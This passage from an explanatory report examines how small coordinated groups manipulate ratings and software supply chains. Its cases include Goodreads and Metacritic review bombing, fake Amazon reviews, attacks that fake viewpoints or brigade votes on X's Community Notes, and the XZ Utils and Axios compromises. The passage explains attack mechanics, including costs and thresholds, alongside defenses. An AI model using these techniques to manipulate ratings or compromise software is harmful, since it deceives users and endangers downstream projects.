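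Charcoal joined the strike and kept SmokeDetector switched off, the technology site DevClass reported, so the strike removed moderators and software together. A few days earlier, while the moderators were still at work, Charcoal's automatic flagging had gone offline for maintenance, and spam filled the home page of one Stack Exchange site for hours. Losing the software alone could evidently do a lot of damage. That spam campaign had been running since February, so the spammers probably had not timed it to the outage.

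## Books, films and games rated before release

A book can collect ratings for months before anyone can buy it, whereas a new Reddit post may wait an hour for its first few votes. In The Bookseller, the thriller writer Jo Furniss described finding a two-star rating for her book *Guilt Trip* on Goodreads, Amazon's site for rating and discussing books, months before publication and before advance copies existed. It was the book's only rating, so one person had determined its score.

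Before release, *h* in the attacker-share formula is close to zero, so a handful of ratings is a majority. If five fake accounts each give an unpublished novel one star, its average is 1.0. Once 20 advance readers have given it four stars, the average is 3.4, and after 500 such ratings it is 3.97. The effect of the fake ratings fades as honest ratings accumulate, unless the low early average keeps those readers away.

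People often call a burst of low ratings "review bombing". The term covers both organized attacks and crowds of sincerely angry customers, and the attacks are hard to stop largely because the two are hard to tell apart.

### Cait Corrain's fake accounts on Goodreads

In 2023 Cait Corrain was waiting for Del Rey, an imprint of Penguin Random House, to publish a first novel, *Crown of Starlight*. The Mary Sue described a group of Goodreads accounts that gave one star to other authors' books due in the first half of 2024, in many cases before the publishers had shipped advance copies. The accounts all gave Corrain's book five stars, liked each other's reviews and upvoted the book on 37 lists. They had been active on around the same days since February 2023.

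The scheme lasted about ten months and ended after the affected authors began hinting at it on social media. Corrain admitted using fake accounts, and her agent and publisher both stopped working with her, according to Associated Press' *Novelist's book is canceled after she acknowledges 'review bombs' of other writers*. Timing clearly mattered, because the same few ratings would hardly have been noticeable on a published novel with hundreds of honest ones.

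When this happened, Goodreads could already pause ratings for a book during unusual activity. Publishers Weekly reported in October 2023 that the site had gained this ability earlier that year. According to LAist, the publishing commentator Jane Friedman expected it to help popular writers but not most others, because small attacks would never trigger it. Corrain's accounts fit that prediction. Goodreads published more than 300 million ratings in a year, so a few odd ones are easy to miss.

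Goodreads added rules for unpublished books in December 2025. Heino (2025), in *Improving Ratings and Reviews on Goodreads*, announced that people who rate such a book must confirm that they have read it, or tried to, and that the site would ask where they got their copy. Users who have marked a book "Want to Read" cannot rate it until they change that label. Goodreads said it wanted to make ratings more trustworthy while keeping those of advance readers, whom publishers rely on for early publicity.

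For Reading Addicts pointed out that nobody has to prove where a copy came from. The new rules probably stop people who give five stars to a book they are looking forward to, but Corrain would only have needed to tell one more lie from each account. Publishers could put a code in every advance copy, which would be much harder to fake, though it would also let them choose who supplies a book's first ratings.

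### *Captain Marvel* on Rotten Tomatoes

Rotten Tomatoes, which publishes separate critic and user scores for films, also showed the percentage of users who wanted to see a forthcoming film until 2019. A month before the superhero film *Captain Marvel* opened, hostile comments about the film and its star, Brie Larson, were accumulating, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *When 'Captain Marvel' became a target, the rules changed*. Dark Horizons' *Rotten Tomatoes Changes System After Trolling* reported a "Want to See" figure of 40% after 25,830 responses. Dark Horizons suspected automated voting because the written comments were much more favorable than the votes.

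A low "Want to See" figure may reflect an honest lack of interest before release, so it does not prove manipulation. But many users mistook the figure for a rating of the film itself. Rotten Tomatoes dropped the percentage on February 25 because of this confusion, according to its *Hello, we're making some changes*. It also closed comments on unreleased films, citing "non-constructive input, sometimes bordering on trolling".

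More than 50,000 user reviews of *Captain Marvel* appeared on the morning it opened, March 8, which Raftery (2019) called impossible for a film that had just come out. CinemaBlend's *Why Thousands Of Captain Marvel Reviews Were Purged From Rotten Tomatoes* gives a count of over 58,000 and attributes it to a bug in the update that mixed pre-release reviews with new ones. Rotten Tomatoes then removed the pre-release reviews.

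Raftery noted that the low user score hardly changed as the number of reviews fell. If the early reviews had caused the low score, removing them should have raised it. Hostile users had probably kept posting after the film opened, when the new rule no longer stopped them. The film still made over $20 million on the Thursday night and was heading for an opening weekend of about $150 million.

In May 2019, Rotten Tomatoes began to count only ratings from confirmed ticket buyers in its default audience score, although readers can switch to a score that includes everyone. Rotten Tomatoes' *We're introducing Verified Ratings and Reviews* explains that the site confirms purchases by matching a user's email address to an account with the ticket seller Fandango. The company wanted to reassure people who distrusted online ratings and to put "significant roadblocks in front of bad actors".

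The requirement makes a large attack expensive. At $10 a ticket, 58,000 false ratings would cost $580,000, and part of that money would go to the makers of the film under attack. The requirement also excludes honest viewers who bought their tickets elsewhere, but enough remained for the system to work on widely shown films. Within months, users had posted over 475,000 verified ratings for more than 130 films, or roughly 3,650 per film, according to Boxoffice Pro's *Rotten Tomatoes Adds More Than 600 Approved Critics in Diversity Initiative*. These figures show how much people used the system but don't measure how many attacks it prevented.

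Under a later rule, described in Rotten Tomatoes' *Introducing the Verified Hot Audience Badge*, a film that analysts expect to earn at least $120 million gets no audience score until it has 500 verified ratings. The company presented the rule as a way to treat large and small films fairly, but it also prevents a few early raters from setting a big film's first score. Where Rotten Tomatoes can't check tickets, it still shows a score that anyone can contribute to.

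### *The Last of Us Part II* on Metacritic

Metacritic combines critics' reviews of a game into a score out of 100 and averages users' ratings into a separate score out of 10. Sony released *The Last of Us Part II* on June 19, 2020. Its critic score was 95, and its user score was 3.4 when Game Rant reported on the dispute. Before release, some opponents had objected to the game's two female leads and a same-sex romance, which trailers had partly revealed. News reports said that a group had planned the low ratings in advance.

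For *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021) collected 65,466 written reviews from the game's first six weeks. Very negative reviews dominated the first four to six days. A wave of very positive ones followed, and after 40 days the user score had settled at 5.7. Part of this correction was also tactical, since some of the later reviewers wrote that they were giving the game an undeserved ten to offset the zeros.

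The researchers searched the 51,120 English reviews for fakes, using signs such as near-identical usernames and copied text. They found 1,722 very suspicious reviews, under 4% of the total. Even if all of them gave the game zero, removing them would raise the average English rating only from 5.0 to about 5.2. The true number of fakes may be higher, because convincing fakes are hard to spot and Metacritic may already have deleted some.

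Other common defenses would not have helped much either. About 79% of the English reviewers had never reviewed anything else on the site, which looks suspicious, but excluding them would have lowered the score, because they gave the game 5.15 on average and reviewers with a track record gave it 4.63. Using the median would have produced a score of four, which only about 4% of reviewers gave, while 27% gave zero and 33% gave ten.

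A few weeks after the game's release, Metacritic began making users wait until 36 hours after any game comes out to review it. GameSpot's *Metacritic Will Delay User Reviews For Games* quotes a spokesperson who said this would give people time to play first. The company denied that the rule was a response to one game. It cited "data-driven research" in support of the rule but does not appear to have published any measurement of its effect.

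The 36-hour wait prevents a score from forming when hardly anyone could have finished the game. It could not have stopped this campaign, which lasted for days, and anyone can write a review immediately and post it when the wait ends. It also doesn't protect older games with few reviews. According to Niche Gamer, one forum user organized a campaign against *AI: The Somnium Files* in February 2020, months after its release, and at first claimed to be proving how easily people could manipulate a Metacritic score.

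Metacritic faced both problems again in November 2026 with *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Users could briefly review the game before its release, and the site had to remove fake reviews, according to VGC's *Metacritic has already had to remove fake GTA 6 user reviews* (2026). The user score was still low after the site closed that gap. Beisiegel's *Grand Theft Auto* (2026) reported scores of 99 from critics and between 4.9 and 5.6 from users a few days after release. Some of the game's fans retaliated by giving low ratings to a rival, the new version of *Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, according to VGC's *As GTA 6 gets review-bombed on Metacritic, GTA fans have started review-bombing* (2026).

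### Sincere anger

Many zero ratings for games are sincere. Coronado-Blázquez (2024), in *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, examined 68 PC games whose user score was at least four points out of ten below the critics' score. The paper used a simple word-counting language model to identify the terms most typical of these games' lowest ratings. Many of the terms concerned money, refunds, broken promises or particular companies. None were political, although political terms were common in reviews of *The Last of Us Part II*, a console game outside this sample.

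The study can't show how many of these ratings were part of organized campaigns, because it identified review bombing by the gap between users' and critics' ratings, and disappointed buyers produce the same gap. For example, players in China lost access to Blizzard's games when the company's agreement with its Chinese partner ended. Two thirds of Metacritic's reviews of Blizzard's *Overwatch 2* are in Chinese, and 97% of those are negative. These players had a real grievance, even if their ratings do little to help buyers in other countries judge the game.

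Some angry early reviews give buyers a useful warning. *Cyberpunk 2077* was released in 2020 with serious technical faults and got very low user scores. Its developer repaired it over the next three years, and its average rose to 7.1, but the first reviewers were right about the game as first released. A 36-hour wait on user reviews hides such warnings from people who buy on the first day, though they can still read reviews by professional critics.

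Cantone and colleagues argue against relying on deletion because, if a site removes angry reviews once a dispute is in the news, the angry users may take it as proof that the site is biased. They propose reversing the Rotten Tomatoes rule by letting people rate a game before release, keeping those ratings, and letting the same people rate it again afterward. The first rating would record expectations. A rush of new accounts is normal just after a big release but suspicious before one, so early ratings could help expose fake accounts. This seems sensible if the site keeps the two scores clearly apart, but the "Want to See" episode shows how easily users confuse them.

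### How long a bad start lasts

Later ratings can dilute a false one only if people still buy the product. *The Fateful First Consumer Review* (Park, Shin and Xie, 2021) compared vacuum cleaners sold by both Amazon and Best Buy. For more than 30% of the models, the first review was positive on one site and negative on the other, a difference that product quality could not explain. Models with a negative first review still had lower ratings and fewer reviews after 36 months, and the gap in the number of reviews grew over time.

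The researchers' explanation is that a bad first review puts off buyers, who then never write the better reviews that would correct it (summarized in University of Florida, 2020). On this account, an early attack can reduce *h* for years. The evidence is weaker than in the Reddit experiments with random votes, because nobody assigned the first reviews at random and the two shops may differ in delivery or customers. The effect should depend on how else people hear about a product. *Captain Marvel* had a huge advertising campaign, whereas a first-time novelist may have little besides a Goodreads page.

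False praise, by contrast, attracts the people who can contradict it. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Each reviewer bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and got a refund from the seller. Research assistants identified about 1,500 products promoted this way between October 2019 and June 2020, and the researchers tracked the products' ratings and sales before, during and after the recruiting.

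Average weekly ratings rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Among products with usable sales figures, sales rose from around 16 units a week to about 20. The fake reviewers made some of those purchases themselves, and sellers also cut prices and advertised more. The researchers used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of the reviews from these other factors, and found that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales.

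When the recruiting stopped, ratings fell below where they had started, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. It rose most for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days. This counts against the idea that sellers of good new products buy reviews simply to get them noticed.

These sellers benefited from Amazon's slow deletion of reviews, and few were exploiting a start-up period. Only 94 of the roughly 1,500 products were in their first month on Amazon when the recruiting began, and the median product already had 45 reviews. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, compared with 23% on others. But half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted only six days. A verified-purchase rule would not have stopped the sellers either, because the reviewers had bought the products.

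## X's Community Notes: decisions made on a handful of ratings

A large enough crowd can drag down a game's average user score whatever other players think. The social network X designed its fact-checking system, Community Notes, to resist such crowds. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. A one-sided crowd should therefore fail however large it is, but a few accounts that seem to belong to the other side can supply the missing agreement.

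### From a draft to a visible note

Contributors need a verified phone number, a clean record and at least six months of activity on X, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). A contributor picks a post and writes a note, usually a sentence or two with links to sources. Other contributors choose which notes to rate and mark each one "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful".

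Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings". X's software repeatedly recalculates the note's score, and if the score gets high enough, X waits at least 30 minutes and then displays the note under the post. People can keep rating it, so a visible note can disappear. X locks a note's status after two weeks, as Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus*. X also publishes the scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the whole process.

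### The bridging algorithm

The scoring method is a form of matrix factorization, a technique that streaming services have used to predict which films a person will like. It models the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

"Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. Their product is positive when the rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness score, which normally must be above 0.40 for the note to appear.

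The software infers raters' viewpoints from the ratings alone. It finds the values that best fit all the ratings together, with a penalty for values far from zero. The penalty is five times as heavy on iₙ, the note's score, as on viewpoints, so the software attributes support to shared viewpoints wherever it can. Only support that viewpoints explain poorly raises the score much.

For a single note, the calculation amounts to fitting a line to points on a graph, with each rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and their rating, adjusted for generosity, on the vertical axis. The line's slope is fₙ, and its height at viewpoint zero is iₙ. The table shows this calculation for invented raters of average generosity, using the penalties in X's software and the average of about 69 ratings per note in the January 2025 data.

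| "Helpful" ratings on the note | Score | Does X show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20, all from viewpoint +0.5 | 0.24 | No |
| 1,000, all from viewpoint +0.5 | 0.29 | No |
| 10 from +0.5 and 10 from −0.5 | 0.44 | Yes |

A thousand supporters from one side raise a note's score less than ten supporters from each side do. The penalty also works like a minimum turnout, because it keeps the score of a note with few ratings close to zero. In this example, a note needs about 16 ratings to pass 0.40, even if its raters are evenly split between the two sides and all support it.

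### Forging agreement between opponents

The software infers an account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so the account's owner can fake a viewpoint. Selvam and colleagues studied a two-stage attack in which accounts first build up rating histories that place them at different points on the viewpoint scale, then all rate the same note "Helpful". In their simulation, 100 accounts each rated 100 existing notes and spread out between about −0.4 and +0.4 on the scale.

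Suppose five accounts at −0.4 join the 20 supporters in the first row of the table. The score rises from 0.24 to 0.41, enough for the note to appear. The five accounts have this much effect because they supply the only apparent support from the other side.

The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings real notes would have needed to cross the threshold. They used notes less than two weeks old, because X had not yet locked their status. The headline result covers only notes with at least ten ratings. The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten well-chosen ratings could push over the threshold.

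| Score before the attack | Attackers' viewpoints between −0.4 and +0.4 | Attackers' viewpoints between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, 10.7% of "lower quality" notes, applies to the lower-scoring half of notes if attackers can take any position on the scale. The figure is 7.0% if they are limited to the positions that the simulated accounts actually reached. "Lower quality" here means a low score, which an accurate note can have because few people have rated it.

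According to the paper, a "Not Helpful" rating can also raise a note's score. Suppose all the existing raters are close to −0.5 and rate the note "Helpful". If someone at −1 then rates it "Not Helpful", the left end of the line drops and the line tilts steeply upward to the right, which raises its height at zero. This happens only when the existing raters are tightly clustered and the new one is more extreme in the same direction. Attackers probably can't make much use of this effect, but it means honest opposition can occasionally help a note.

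Selvam and colleagues estimated that ten ratings would cost an attacker $30.50, made up of $30 for ten phone numbers for a month and 50 cents for the time spent rating. This excludes preparing the accounts, which must be six months old. Building their histories as in the simulation would add $50 at the same five cents per rating.

These results apply to the core algorithm without X's other protections. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, checks how a score changes without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side of the scale. Attackers who fake their viewpoints can easily satisfy the last rule. The search for accounts that vote together should work better, especially if a group reuses its accounts, but the paper does not measure how many of the simulated attacks this search would have caught.

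As part of the research, X added a defense that compares a note's overall score with a second score based only on ratings that X requested from contributors. If the two differ too much, X does not display the note. An attacker cannot choose which accounts X asks. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the estimated cost to roughly $3,000 per note. The defense works only if enough of the people X asks respond. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, which gave them unusually good access to the system but also an interest in presenting the defense as effective.

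### Voting notes out of view

A group can also use its ratings to hide a correction. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Some raters voted down helpful notes that leaned one way and rated everything else honestly.

When these bad raters made up about 20% of all raters, the share of targeted helpful notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to 1%, while other notes were largely unaffected. If honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, bad raters could suppress nine in ten targeted notes while making up as little as 5% of all raters.

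X's algorithm has a filter that should remove such people. It excludes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the notes' eventual statuses. But a large enough group changes those statuses, so its members begin to look accurate. A median has a similar weakness.

Taking over the whole system looks harder than the simulation's percentages suggest. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) counted about 605,000 people who rated at least one note a month, so 5–20% of raters would be roughly 30,000 to 121,000 accounts. Hiding a single note should take far fewer, because a real group can all vote on the same note, whereas the simulation scattered bad raters across notes at random.

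CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), a report by Columbia University's Tow Center, describes attempts to sway Community Notes by recruiting raters. In March 2025 an account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. A correcting note appeared about three hours after someone proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging service, to rate the note "Not Helpful", and the note disappeared after about 24 hours. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel. It could not tell how many subscribers rated the note, or whether the note would have disappeared anyway.

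The news site Indicator found that a smaller group of five accounts voted down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts by Conservative politicians and party accounts during the 2024 British election. An unusually large share of those notes later disappeared, although the group did not always succeed and some of its objections were correct. Five accounts are a tiny fraction of all raters, so if they changed the outcomes, they must have done so by concentrating on notes already close to the threshold.

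### How many people rate

Of the 1.85 million notes in Selvam and colleagues' data, 88.1% had the status "Needs More Ratings" and 7.9% were visible. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* points out that this status also covers notes with dozens of ratings whose support comes mainly from one side, so the share of notes that lack ratings is smaller than 88%.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) analyzes 35 million ratings of 437,396 notes, an average of about 80 per note. But ratings are unevenly distributed, and many notes get few or none. Even a note that X displays receives an average of only about 32 ratings in the four hours before and four hours after it appears, so five or ten coordinated ratings are a substantial share.

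De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) found in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* that the numbers of ratings and active raters had stayed roughly flat for two years up to October 2025. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that 46% of people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 34% of those who started in the first half of 2024. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of notes X displayed also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

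In May 2025 an outage briefly made all notes invisible. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. By the attacker-share formula, a group of fixed size facing 57% of the usual honest ratings would have had the influence of a group almost twice as large. But because no notes were visible, a group had none to suppress and nothing to gain immediately, and no one seems to have checked whether suspicious ratings increased. The outage is better evidence that honest people contribute less when they can't see results.

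Community Notes now relies less on people to write notes. In 2025, X began letting developers submit notes written by AI. R Street counted 31,464 of these notes from 24 accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. Their share of new notes rose from 0.2% to 12.7% over those months, while people continued to write between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Indicator reported that by May 2026, eight AI writers accounted for 50.3% of all visible notes.

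Human contributors still decide which of these notes appear, so AI writers add to the raters' work without adding raters. This could spread ratings more thinly, although R Street's figures suggest a partial offset. Raters gave 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed and 908 for every human one, because X displayed a larger share of the AI notes. The greater risk may be that eight accounts now supply half of the displayed notes, which makes those accounts attractive targets for anyone who wants to influence the notes themselves.

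### Does timing matter here?

Neither manipulation study models when ratings arrive. Selvam and colleagues added ratings to a fixed set, and Truong and colleagues varied the attackers' share of all raters. The line-drawing example shows how timing could matter. With 20 supporters at +0.5 and five fake opponents at −0.4, the note passed with a score of 0.41. If 20 real opponents at −0.5 then rate it "Not Helpful", the score falls to 0.20, and the group would need more than 30 fake opponents instead of five to pass the threshold.

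If 980 more supporters arrive instead, the score rises to 0.46. Total participation is therefore the wrong measure of a quiet period in Community Notes. A note can be vulnerable even at the busiest hour if everyone rating it comes from one side, and it stays vulnerable until enough honest people from the other side arrive.

X's waiting period gives contributors time to rate a note before it appears. In October 2024, X announced that notes could appear less than 20 minutes after a post, according to Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with 'lightning notes'*. In March 2025, it introduced a 30-minute minimum wait, during which contributors can preview and rate the note. The wait can last up to three hours if a statistical model predicts that the note will later lose its status. Two weeks later, X added the "burstiness" of ratings, meaning how closely they cluster in time,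 to the model's inputs. A sudden rush of ratings can therefore delay a note but cannot permanently block it, because its score still determines whether it appears.

Chuai and colleagues provide the best evidence of what happens when more people rate a note. Of the 43,782 displayed notes in their data, 30.2% later disappeared. The data end in mid-2024, before X introduced the 30-minute minimum. Ratings jumped by 39.3% as soon as a note appeared, and by 89.5% for notes that would later disappear. People with rating histories like that of the note's author became more favorable, while those with opposing histories became more negative.

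So the first decision often rests on a sample of raters that differs from the people who see the note afterward. This start-up effect doesn't require an attack. Chuai and colleagues consider partisan or strategic voting a more likely cause of the disappearances than bad notes, but acknowledge that their data can't separate coordinated voting from ordinary disagreement. When they reran the algorithm without the opponents' later ratings, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose. This only weakly supports their explanation, since removing mostly negative ratings would raise a bad note's score too.

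The Telegram appeals came after a note was visible, when more people were rating it, so they don't fit the usual pattern of attacking during a lull. A group has reason to wait because a note can't be hidden before it appears. X's reputation rules may have given it another reason. According to a 2024 copy of Community Notes' *Contributor Scores*, only ratings made before a note's first verdict generally count toward a rater's reputation, but later ratings affect the note's status just as much. This rule stops people from improving their reputation by copying a known result, but it also lets a group vote down visible notes with little risk to its reputation.

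X can restore a wrongly hidden note at any time in the first two weeks. Restoring it late may make little difference, because most people see a post within hours, and de la Fuente and colleagues found that the median helpful note arrives more than 15 hours after the post. The two-week lock would matter more for a note on a post that people keep sharing. A group could save its votes for the last hours before the lock, much as Humpy's group did at Compound. None of these studies looked for such late votes, although X's public data include the time of each rating.

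## XZ Utils and Axios: open-source code with too few reviewers

A change to an open-source program may need only one person's approval, whereas a Community Note needs support from people who usually disagree. In 2022, the volunteer who ran XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, gave a new contributor more control after complaints from accounts that nobody has traced. The contributor later hid a backdoor in the software. In March 2026, attackers took over the account of the lead maintainer of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, and published malicious versions that stayed available for about three hours.

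### How a change reaches users

Anyone can read open-source code and propose a change to it, called a patch, on the project's mailing list or website. Other people can comment on the patch, but only the project's maintainers can accept it into the official code, and they don't have to follow the comments. From time to time, a maintainer bundles the accepted changes into a numbered release.

JavaScript and Python developers publish releases on public registries, mainly npm and PyPI. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) explains that a new release there becomes available worldwide within seconds. Linux distributions, which assemble many programs into an operating system, are slower because their own maintainers review and package each new version first.

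A project can have millions of users and hardly any reviewers. Most people who use XZ got it as a component of other software, and they have no reason to read its code while it works. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) notes that a single developer or a small team maintains most npm packages. As a package gains users, its maintainers receive more requests and bug reports but don't necessarily get more help.

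### XZ Utils: the handover

Lasse Collin designed the XZ file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008, and was still running the project in 2021. The programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the start of the attack to October 29, 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch to the project's mailing list, and later sent useful ones.

On April 22, 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Tan's patches was still pending, though Collin had already accepted four others. In May, an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologized for being slow, wrote that he had too little time and energy for the project, and mentioned that Tan might take a bigger role.

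The complaints became harsher. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote on June 7. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems and other difficulties limited what he could do. He also reminded the list that XZ was an "unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later, Ens sympathized, then urged him to hand over part of the work. On June 29, Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

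By the end of 2022, Tan could change the official code directly. In March 2023, Tan published a first release and arranged to receive reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service for open-source projects. From then on, catching problems in XZ through OSS-Fuzz depended partly on Tan.

### XZ Utils: the backdoor

On February 23, 2024, Tan added the backdoor to the official code, hiding it in files that looked like test data, and released it the next day in version 5.6.0. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, the usual tool for controlling a computer remotely, without logging in.

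Tan then tried to get the new version into Linux distributions quickly. Debian added it to its "unstable" branch on February 26 and its "testing" branch on March 5. Tan also emailed a Fedora developer to get it into Fedora 40. In late March, an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt the next backdoored release, 5.6.1, and other unfamiliar accounts supported the request. Debian did so on March 27.

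The next day, the developer Andres Freund privately warned Debian and other distributions about the backdoor, and on March 29 he warned the public. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

After more than two years of patience, the attacker may have been in a hurry by this stage. On February 29, a developer had proposed a change to another Linux component that would have defeated the backdoor, and the component's maintainers accepted it on March 5. Cox cites speculation by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that the attacker knew this change was coming and sped up the plan.

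### Two voices on a quiet mailing list

The evidence that the accounts worked together is circumstantial. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and were never used to write to the XZ list again. Cox thinks someone probably created them to push Collin into giving Tan more control. One such account would prove little, since a real user might also create an address for a single mailing list. Coordination is much more plausible because several of these accounts asked for what Tan needed, especially since similar accounts appeared again in 2024.

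If the accounts were coordinated, a very small group could look like a community. Cox's timeline lists seven messages from Kumar and Ens over two months, including one in which Ens told Collin that "the community desires more". If these two were the only people discussing who should run XZ, the attacker share was 100%. If 20 regular users had joined the discussion, the share would have been 9%. The timeline includes only selected messages, so it doesn't show the true share.

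XZ was quiet for years, so the hour or day of each message did not matter. A longer discussion period would not have helped, because there was no busy period to wait for.

The complaints may have only sped up a handover that would have happened anyway. Collin mentioned a bigger role for Tan on May 19, and Cox's timeline lists only two messages from the suspicious accounts by then. Tan had also been doing real work for months, and Collin needed help.

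A project with several active maintainers would probably have resisted this part of the attack better. Collin could have shared the work with people he already knew, and complaints from two strangers would have mattered less. Additional reviewers might still have missed the backdoor itself. XZ's documentation already explained that many of its test files had no readable source code, so new ones didn't look odd. Tan left the script that activated the backdoor out of the public code and added it only to the release archive, where maintainers often include extra build files.

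### Axios: three hours on March 31

Axios helps JavaScript programs exchange data with websites and other online services, and developers download it about 100 million times a week. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes an account of the attack by Jason Saayman, Axios's lead maintainer. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a workspace on Slack, a messaging service. The workspace contained what Saayman presumes were fake profiles of the company's staff and of other open-source maintainers.

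The attackers then held a video meeting in which several people seemed to take part. During the call, Saayman received a message that something on the computer was out of date and installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the machine and access to the npm account. As in the XZ attack, a group of apparently independent people may have made a stranger seem trustworthy.

Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. Other maintainers said someone had tried a similar approach on them and failed, according to The Hacker News (2026).

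The attackers hid their malicious code in a separate package and made the new versions of Axios install it automatically. The times in the table come from Saayman's account, Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026), and Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30, 05:57 | Attackers publish a harmless version of the separate package |
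| March 30, 23:59 | Attackers add the malicious code to it |
| March 31, 00:05 | Socket's automated scanner flags the package |
| March 31, 00:21 | Attackers publish the first malicious version of Axios |
| March 31, 01:00 | Attackers publish a second one, for users of an older series |
| March 31, 01:38 | Another Axios maintainer starts trying to warn users |
| March 31, about 03:15 | npm removes both versions |
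| March 31, 04:08 | Saayman acknowledges the attack |

Socket flagged the separate package about 16 minutes before Axios began to install it, but npm continued to distribute both for about three hours. The Axios maintainer who responded first, known as DigitalBrainJS, had fewer permissions than Saayman's stolen account and could not lock the attackers out. DigitalBrainJS wrote, "Whatever I fix, he will 'fix' it after me," according to Trend Micro's *Axios NPM Package Compromised*. The attackers also deleted public warnings from the project's page. DigitalBrainJS eventually had to ask npm to intervene.

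Automated updates spread the malicious version much faster than people could respond. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* found that Dependabot, a GitHub service that keeps projects' components up to date, put the malicious version into a public project within five minutes. At least 895 public projects upgraded to a malicious version. Bots proposed 154 of these upgrades, and in 50 cases a bot also accepted the change with no human involved.

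### Did the attackers choose the hour?

The Axios attackers took over an account, so they did not need to outnumber anyone. A quiet hour could have helped them only by delaying the correction. When the first malicious version appeared, it was evening in New York and the middle of the night in most of Europe. Saayman's first public response came almost four hours later, which would fit someone who was asleep, but also someone who was away from the computer.

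The timelines by Datadog Security Labs and Trend Micro give no reason for the hour. The attackers prepared the separate package 18 hours ahead, so they could have chosen a time when the maintainers were likely to be asleep, but this doesn't show that they did. They released the first malicious version at 9:21 a.m. North Korean time, so they may just have been starting work. But someone registered the web address that controlled the malware at about 1 a.m. North Korean time, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The group's members may also work from other countries.

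A quiet hour also has a disadvantage for attackers, since fewer developers are likely to be installing software. The attack would have succeeded at any hour, because the first automatic upgrade came five minutes later, before any maintainer could have responded. But if Saayman had been at the computer, npm might have heard about the problem sooner and fewer projects would have installed the malware.

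However, the response was not unusually slow. *axios Compromised on npm* (Kurmi, 2026) estimates that the first malicious Axios version was available for 2 hours 53 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes similar attacks that month on two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, whose malicious versions PyPI blocked after 2 hours 32 minutes and 3 hours 42 minutes respectively. It is therefore only conjecture that the attackers timed the release for the maintainers' absence.

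### Release cooldowns

Developers can protect themselves from short attacks with a release cooldown, which blocks any release younger than a set age, often seven days, so that other people have time to find and remove a malicious one. The two-day delay before Compound's program could pay out the treasury's tokens worked in much the same way. A data collector can similarly hold back a snapshot of text until editors have had time to correct it.

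William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025). According to *Package managers need to cool down*, Woodruff examined ten past attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have protected most users from them. The table applies the same test to XZ and four attacks on package registries, including the s1ngularity attack on npm packages.

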